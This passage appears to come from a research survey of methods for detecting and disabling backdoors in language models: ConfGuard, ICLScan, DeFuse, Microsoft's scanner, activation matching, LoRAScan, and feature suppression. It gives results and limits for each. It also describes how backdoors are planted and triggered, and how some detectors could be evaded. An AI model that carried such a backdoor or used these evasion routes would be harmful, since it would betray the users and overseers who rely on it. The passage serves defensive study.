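The detectors described so far examine mainly the input. *ConfGuard* monitors only the answer as the model writes it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary writing, one token gets nearly all the probability at some steps, while at others several tokens share it because the sentence could continue in several ways. When a backdoored model produces a fixed piece of text it has learned, one token gets nearly all the probability at every step until that text ends. *ConfGuard* calls this a "sequence lock".

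Repetition in training makes a backdoored model unusually confident when it produces the attacker's text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain that text and the model goes through the data three times, it trains on the text 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. ConfGuard raises an alarm when the most likely token has a probability above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. A model sampling from these probabilities would produce the same 11 tokens at least 89% of the time.

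The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, with a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. ConfGuard detected close to 100% of the attacks and raised few false alarms in the great majority of cases. It needs only the probability of the top token, which many online services provide, and it adds almost no delay. Its good results with the style triggers show that a trigger can look natural without hiding the backdoor from this kind of test.

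ProAttack instead escapes detection because its output is short. The experiments did not use a task prompt as a trigger, but a classifier's answer is a single label, far too short for a run of more than ten tokens. Even the radiology test's "no treatment needed" would normally be too short on its own. Lowering the limit to one token would flag a large share of correct answers, because a sentiment classifier is often very confident when it is right.

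For ConfGuard to work, the attacker's text also has to be the same each time. In its main experiments, the text was a fixed computer command. Virtual prompt injection, which makes a model describe a politician negatively, produces different sentences for every question, so there is no reason to expect a long run of near-certain tokens. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to scanners that search a model for a fixed output in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. The same security flaw can be written in many ways, so these scanners have no single sequence to find in a model poisoned to produce it.

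False alarms could be more common in ordinary use than in these tests. A model that recites a software licence or copies a passage from the user's message might well write more than ten near-certain tokens in a row. An operator would want to measure the false alarm rate on real traffic before letting the detector stop answers automatically.

### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan*, presented in 2025, uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without training. The tester invents a new trigger and writes a prompt in which a small share of the examples pair it with a suspected malicious output. The tester then adds the trigger to other requests and counts how often the model produces that output. Backdoored models learn the new trigger much more easily, so a success rate above a set threshold suggests the model is backdoored.

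The method needs only the model's answers and works on models that write free text. Its precision, recall and AUC were all close to 1 across a range of models and attacks. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the test flags.

This approach could suit natural triggers because the tester never has to find the original one. If the model has become too ready to produce the malicious output, it should not matter whether the attacker's trigger was a nonsense word or a sensible question. This remains a reasonable guess, because the paper's summary of its results does not mention a task prompt as a trigger. The tester must also choose an output to test for, which is manageable when the concern is a refusal or a known kind of harmful answer, but harder when it is a slant on an unknown topic.

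The test may also work poorly for classification. The attacker's target output there is an ordinary label, which a clean model often gives, and a capable clean model can learn a new labeling rule from a few examples. Clean and backdoored models would probably differ less than they would with a strange output that is hard to get from a clean model. A tester could check this by running the same test on a similar model from a trusted source.

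### Conditional rules hidden in text

Training data and trial questions are little help when the backdoor is an instruction in the text given to a deployed model. It makes more sense to check that text before the model acts on it. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) built DeFuse, which scans documents, emails and web pages as an AI agent retrieves them. It looks for instructions to do something harmful later, once some condition is met.

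DeFuse splits a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each with a small, fast classifier and uses the highest score for the whole document. A short instruction in a long email would barely affect an average over the full text, but it can fill most of one window. The classifier was trained on 7,844 texts, half of them ordinary emails and half conditional instructions assembled by a program. Using an innocuous condition, such as a polite remark from the user, does not help the attacker much, because the detector responds to the whole pattern of a condition followed by a harmful request.

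The researchers compared it with three published detectors of prompt injection, first as released and then after retraining on conditional instructions. The table shows how many of 1,870 documents with such instructions each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of 3,998 harmless documents.

| Detector | Caught as released | Caught after training on conditional instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% |
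| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| DeFuse | No earlier release | 99.6% |

The older detectors had mainly lacked the right examples. DeFuse's AUC was 0.9994, and it took about 1.2 milliseconds per document, compared with 31 to 139 milliseconds for the others. But the same program generated the training and test instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues removed test items whose harmful request also appeared in the training data, though the remaining items still shared sentence patterns with it. They acknowledge that the gains apply to instructions like those in the training data and that DeFuse is not hardened against an attacker who adapts to it.

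Performance on documents did not predict performance in a working agent. Without a defence, the agent carried out the hidden instruction in 34.3% of trials. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless material, the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard cut this to 7.5% and 8.1%, but DeFuse only cut it to 25.8%. The agent's tools return text in a format quite unlike an email, and DeFuse gave 4.5% of the harmless items a near-maximum score for being malicious. No threshold could separate those items from real attacks, so the researchers had to use a much stricter one than they intended. Allowing DeFuse 5% false alarms cut the rate to 3.0%, the lowest in the comparison, but the other detectors were held to 1%, so the comparison is not fair.

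A 5% false alarm rate is also high for an agent that reads many items. If it retrieves 20 during a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Long documents make the problem worse, because each extra window is another chance of a mistake. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of windows, the chance that it flags a harmless document with N windows is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

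If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, the formula gives a 98% chance of flagging a harmless document of about 2,000 words, which has some 400 windows. The formula is only a guide because overlapping windows are not independent, but measured error rates also rose steeply with length. With one fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged 6% of harmless 20-word texts, 31% of 100-word texts, 86% of 500-word texts and every 2,000-word text. Its ability to rank documents hardly declined, with an AUC of 0.998 even at 2,000 words, so the problem can be fixed by raising the threshold as documents get longer. To flag only 5% of harmless 2,000-word documents, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one window in 7,800.

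DeFuse was designed for retrieved text, where an instruction to the agent is suspicious in itself. It would be harder to use on the system prompt of a custom chatbot, the setting Zhang and colleagues studied. Legitimate system prompts contain many conditional rules, such as what to do when a customer asks for a refund, so a condition is weak evidence of a backdoor. A platform that screens these prompts would have to judge whether each rule serves the chatbot's stated purpose.

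## Detection from a model's weights and internal activity

A defender who has a model's files can read its weights and record its activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The weights and activations may be the only evidence available about a downloaded model, since its maker keeps the training data and outsiders don't know which prompts would trigger a backdoor.

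A defender may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, what triggers it, or how to switch it off. A method can do one of these jobs well and the others badly. For example, a program that flags triggered requests may not identify the trigger or remove the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well.

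The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, repeating this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often write whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text, places each one before ordinary questions and gives it a score. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

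The score combines three signals. The first is attention. When a trigger is present, the rest of the request draws on it very little, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second is entropy, which measures how random the output is. Entropy is 2 bits if four next words are equally likely and zero if one word is certain, so a trigger that leads to a fixed answer pushes it towards zero. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate trigger is present.

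Part of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, which makes scanning easier, although the score does not measure this effect. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The scanner can therefore succeed by finding only a fragment of the trigger. In one case, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code the model wrote.

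The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. When it missed a backdoor, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten.

The researchers also ran ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a second trigger. It had scored close to 100% in its original paper. In four groups of models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, ICLScan caught between 0% and 67% of the models in each group, even though the researchers gave it the exact sentence to look for. Microsoft's scanner caught between 67% and 100% of the models in the same groups. ICLScan's original results may therefore not hold for other models.

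All the triggers in these tests were fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a general audience, adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response.

ProAttack's trigger, an ordinary task prompt, is also a fixed string, so a text-generating model trained on it might leak it. The final check would be a bigger obstacle to detection, because it looks for insecure code or for answers that become nearly identical across different questions, and a sentiment classifier already gives only one of two answers. A defender would need a different check, such as testing whether a leaked prompt makes the model give the same label to 20 varied reviews.

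### Triggers with no fixed wording

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model would leak a trigger that depends on meaning. They had trained Qwen2.5 7B to reply with a quotation from the Harry Potter villain whenever a user expressed obsessive love of the series, but merely mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor.

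The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book's title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

This was only a partial test of Microsoft's scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510. The model might have leaked more under a wider search. But even dozens of leaked poisoned examples would each have expressed the obsession in different words, and because the scanner looks for recurring strings, it might still have found nothing useful.

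### Activation matching

Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a copy that lacks the backdoor. The defender starts with a public model they trust, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. If none of those requests resembles the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then gives both models new requests and calculates

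score = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

A high score indicates that the suspect processes the request in a way the copy did not learn.

The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. Four had triggers with no fixed wording: obsession with Harry Potter, openly racist remarks, severe emotional distress, and a claim to work for the federal government combined with a question about policy. The other four had fixed text as triggers. Triggered requests scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

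A real defender would not have any triggered requests, so the scores of requests similar to them matter more. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten requests on varied subjects. In the Harry Potter model, requests about the books in general scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and requests showing an obsession with other fictional worlds scored about 3. In the model triggered by distress, requests from users who had recently lost a parent scored 6.8. The method also picked out each half of the combined trigger separately, with questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scoring about 3. Someone who read the highest-scoring groups for each model could make a good guess at its trigger.

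The results are less informative about false alarms, because some group will rank first even when the model is clean. The researchers treat a score of 1.645 standard deviations as high, but about 5% of groups, or 26 of the 518, would exceed that by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. They measured how well the ranking placed the relevant groups, but not how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a more general collection might give weaker clues.

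The choice of anchor also affects the results. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the scores of triggered requests fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. For one of these models, none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant.

In the Harry Potter model, a stronger backdoor was easier to detect. The signal crossed the threshold within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still activating on the wrong requests, and kept rising until the backdoor became reliable. The researchers could move the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th by training the model to resemble the anchor more closely, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered requests. They tried this on only one backdoor, so other triggers might be easier to hide.

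Activation matching could miss a trigger that is a task prompt, like ProAttack's, because it relies on matching requests that don't contain the trigger. If a common task prompt appeared among them, the copy could learn the backdoor too, and the difference between the models would disappear. A defender could keep task prompts out of the matching set and use them only for scoring. However, the copy then wouldn't have been matched on any task prompts, so harmless ones might also score highly.

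### Deciding what counts as harmful

In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing what harmful behaviour to look for. They give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a request starts with "Respond Spanish:" and in the user's language otherwise. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's, but users want models to follow such instructions. A detector that flagged every phrase with a strong effect on the answer would flag this one and a huge number of others.

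Backdoors are especially hard to detect from a model's weights and internal activity when the trigger is an ordinary instruction, because instructions are supposed to change what a model does. The weights may show that a prompt has a strong effect, but not whether the developer or an attacker intended it.

A defender can still start without knowing the harm, since Microsoft's scanner and activation matching both find candidates without it. The defender needs that knowledge later, to decide whether a candidate is a backdoor. For the code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted security flaws, so they had already decided that insecure code was the harm. With activation matching, a person has to interpret the ranking. For example, when the researchers used the base model as the anchor for the ordinary released version of Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. They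 caution that this does not show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

### Searching for a planted trigger

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests or changed the sentiment of their answers. In the tests they describe, the trigger was either a single common token or a natural phrase about a politician, added to the end of the request. The defender knew the harmful behaviour and had the weights, but not the training data.

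The researchers first tried a gradient search, which repeatedly changes a piece of text in whatever way most increases the harmful behaviour. It found text that made the models comply but recovered none of the planted triggers. A second version also rewarded changes to the model's internal representation of refusal. It found more effective jailbreaks but again recovered no triggers. Many pieces of text can break a model's refusals, and nothing in the search favours the one the attacker planted.

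The researchers then used curvature, which measures how the gradient changes, to estimate how much a token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only make refusal less likely. This scan recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

That is a clear improvement, but the post does not break down the 42% by type of trigger or report how often the scan would flag a trigger in a clean model. The scan also examines one vocabulary item at a time, so it could miss a task prompt, which is a sentence of common words that may each have little effect alone.

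The researchers also tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers as candidates. In several models, the planted trigger was among the most effective, but many other tokens also made these models comply. In Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. A defender who ran this test would not know which token the attacker had chosen, but would know that the model was unsafe to use.

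Many of the models also had visible side effects. Their scores on three general tests barely changed, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ranged from about 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it was easy to see that something was wrong with these models but hard to recover the trigger. They consider their attacks crude, so a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs.

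Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a similar problem with triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce the known harmful behaviour, then tried to infer the trigger from those changes. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. So even a defender who knows the harmful behaviour may be unable to infer a natural trigger.

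### Activation spikes in LoRA adapters

A defender who trusts the base model but not a downloaded LoRA adapter can monitor the adapter alone. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this by recording what comes out of the adapter's first narrow matrix, A, at each place where the adapter attaches to the model. They calculate

spike score = M × ln(1 + M / a)

where M is the largest activation at any token in the request and a is the average over all its tokens. If M is 10 and a is 1, the score is about 24. If M is 10 and a is 5, it is only 11. A high score therefore requires a strong response concentrated on a few tokens.

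Before using an adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. LoRAScan then rejects any request whose average score at those points is unusually high.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters across five models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered requests and passed 96.6% of 12,475 clean ones. The choice of which attachment points to monitor was important, since monitoring all of them caught only 81% of triggered requests.

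The false-alarm rate of 3.4% is much higher than intended. If the scores of clean requests followed a normal distribution, the threshold would flag about 0.1% of them. Forty prompts are probably too few to estimate the rate of such a rare event, and the test requests may also have differed from those prompts. If a service received 10,000 requests a day, ten of them containing the trigger, LoRAScan would reject nearly all ten and about 340 clean requests.

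The study also tested ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of near-certain tokens, and got much worse results than the original ConfGuard paper reported. ConfGuard caught every triggered request when the backdoor produced refusals, which tend to use the same wording. When the backdoor inserted negative remarks, ConfGuard caught between 0% and 21% of triggered requests, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged between 32% and 82% of clean ones.

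The triggers in the LoRAScan tests were words, phrases and combinations of words. The benchmark includes virtual prompt injection, but with a phrase as the trigger instead of a topic. A style or topic may affect the whole request without causing a spike at any one token. A task prompt might cause a spike because it is a fixed piece of text, but the effect could also be spread over all its words.

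LoRAScan also checks requests rather than adapters, so it may show nothing unusual until a triggered request arrives. Lelle's probe statistics can flag a suspicious adapter before anyone uses it.

### Features shared by different backdoors

A detector trained on one known backdoor would be more useful if it could also detect others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for internal signals that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time.

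The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3 8B and recorded which features changed most. They did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a fixed threat, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

They then trained a classifier on only the first of these backdoors to recognise triggered prompts, and applied it to others without further training. Across six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The best single feature for each model did better, at 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would need labelled examples of the unknown backdoor to identify it.

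These scores are well above chance, which supports the idea that backdoors have something in common, but they are too low for a detector used on its own. Even at an AUC of 0.81, a clean prompt would score as more suspicious than a triggered one in about a fifth of comparisons. The paper does not report a false-alarm rate at any threshold.

Most of the triggers were tags, passwords or set phrases. The most natural trigger was a line giving the user's country, which made the model give harmful advice. Such a line would not seem strange in a customer's request, but it is still a much more specific signal than the wording of a common task.

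*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that when a trigger switched off refusals, the model represented harmful requests much as it represented harmless ones. A detector that looks for internal signs of harmful intent could therefore miss these requests. Comparing the model with a clean version is less likely to miss them, because the clean version should still represent them as harmful.

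### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor who doesn't want to run a suspicious model can examine its weights instead. Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspicious model's, which leaves the changes made by fine-tuning, and calculates how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to detect a token, that token should score highly.

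The raw scores are misleading because different fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a set of clean fine-tunes:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 1. Another token scores 3 in the suspect model and averages 1 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z-score is 8. The second token is the better candidate despite its lower raw score. In all three models where Khilar tried both methods, the z-scores identified part of the trigger, while the raw scores identified none of it.

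The 14 backdoored models in the main test were versions of SmolLM2 360M and GPT-2 medium, and each trigger was an invented two-word heading. The training data also contained similar headings with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting unusual headings. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases.

Khilar also used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a different learning rate from the reference models. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. With only six clean models, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

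The method may not work as well on larger models. Khilar tested no models above 0.5 billion parameters, and Lelle's measure of adapter weights worked much worse on a larger model. Attackers who adapt to the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

A task prompt would be a difficult case even without such an attacker. Khilar notes that the statistic is worst at identifying triggers made of common tokens, which task prompts usually contain. The method also scores tokens one at a time, and an auditor would learn very little if it returned the word "sentence" from a model trained to classify sentences.

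### What each method needs

The table lists what a defender would need in addition to the suspect model or adapter, and which triggers the researchers tried.

| Method | Also needed | What it returns | Triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing | Candidate triggers | Fixed strings |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean anchor model and ordinary requests | A ranking of request types | Four based on meaning, four on fixed text |
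| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | Knowledge of the harmful behaviour | Candidate triggers | A single token and a natural phrase |
| LoRAScan (Obidov and colleagues) | The trusted base model and 40 clean prompts | Suspicious requests | Words, phrases and combinations of words |
| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | A clean base model, sparse autoencoders and a known backdoor | Suspicious requests | Mostly fixed strings, plus a stated country |
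| Weight reading (Khilar) | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | One token from the trigger | Invented two-word headings |

None of these studies used an ordinary task prompt as the trigger. Activation matching has the best evidence for detecting natural triggers, since it worked on four triggers with no fixed wording. The curvature scan was tested on a natural phrase, among other triggers, but its 42% recovery rate does not show how well it did on that phrase.

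A detection rate measured at one training intensity may also not hold at another, as Yan and colleagues found with older detectors.

### Switching a backdoor off

A feature that reveals a trigger may not control what the model does next. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers added harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German.

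The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for a translation. Without the translation requests, they might have confused a feature that responds to French in general with one that responds to the trigger. They rated the features by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then removed the features to see whether the language switch stopped, and activated them artificially to see whether it started without the trigger.

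In the larger model, two types of autoencoder found features that detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the features found by one type reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, compared with up to 6 points for the other type. The German trigger was also easy to detect but hard to control, perhaps because the models had seen little German in training.

A feature's location also affected how well it controlled the switch. Features in the parts of the model that combine information from different words, or transform it within a layer, often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the switch. Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, controlled it best. Earlier work on the French trigger found that early parts of the model recognise the phrase, the residual stream carries the signal, and the last layer turns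 it into French words. Blocking one part that recognises the phrase may therefore do little if the signal still reaches the residual stream.

Antoun and colleagues needed prompts containing the known triggers to find these features, so their approach could help a defender disable a known backdoor but not discover an unknown one. The triggers were also fixed Latin phrases that were out of place in English text.

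Mahmoud and colleagues tried to suppress backdoors with the features that several of them share. They changed the model's activations as it ran:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activation, d is the direction associated with a feature, and α is the size of the change. A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it.

Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that misclassified sentiment, by 79% for the one triggered by the user's country, and by 44% for one that caused refusals. The researchers had not used any of these three backdoors to select the feature. Suppressing a different feature eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment one. When an attacker had edited the weights directly instead of training the model, suppressing the best feature reduced the ASR by only 42%.

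A defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present doesn't know which feature to suppress. The researchers acknowledge that suppressing too broad a set of features could affect normal behaviour.

A defender who trains the model can block the shared features from the start. In experiments, this reduced the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3 8B from 95% to 3%, without needing the trigger or the poisoned examples. It hardly helped against the country backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, where the ASR fell from 32% to 29%.

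Weights that reveal a trigger may not control the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger was still readable after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor who finds a trigger in the weights should test whether it still activates the backdoor, and test again after any attempt to remove it.

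Blocking triggered requests avoids the need to repair the model. In the LoRAScan tests by Obidov and colleagues, backdoors produced the attacker's behaviour on 97.4% of triggered requests with no defence and on 1.45% with LoRAScan. Further training on clean data reduced the rate to 9.1%, but the rate of unwanted behaviour on requests without the trigger rose from 3.2% to 7.8%. Six other ways of changing the model or its output left the average rate on triggered requests above 90%.

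Blocking is harder to justify when the trigger is an ordinary task prompt, because the service would be rejecting reasonable requests. An operator who has identified the prompt could instead reword it before it reaches the model, after checking on inputs with known answers that the new wording does not also activate the backdoor.
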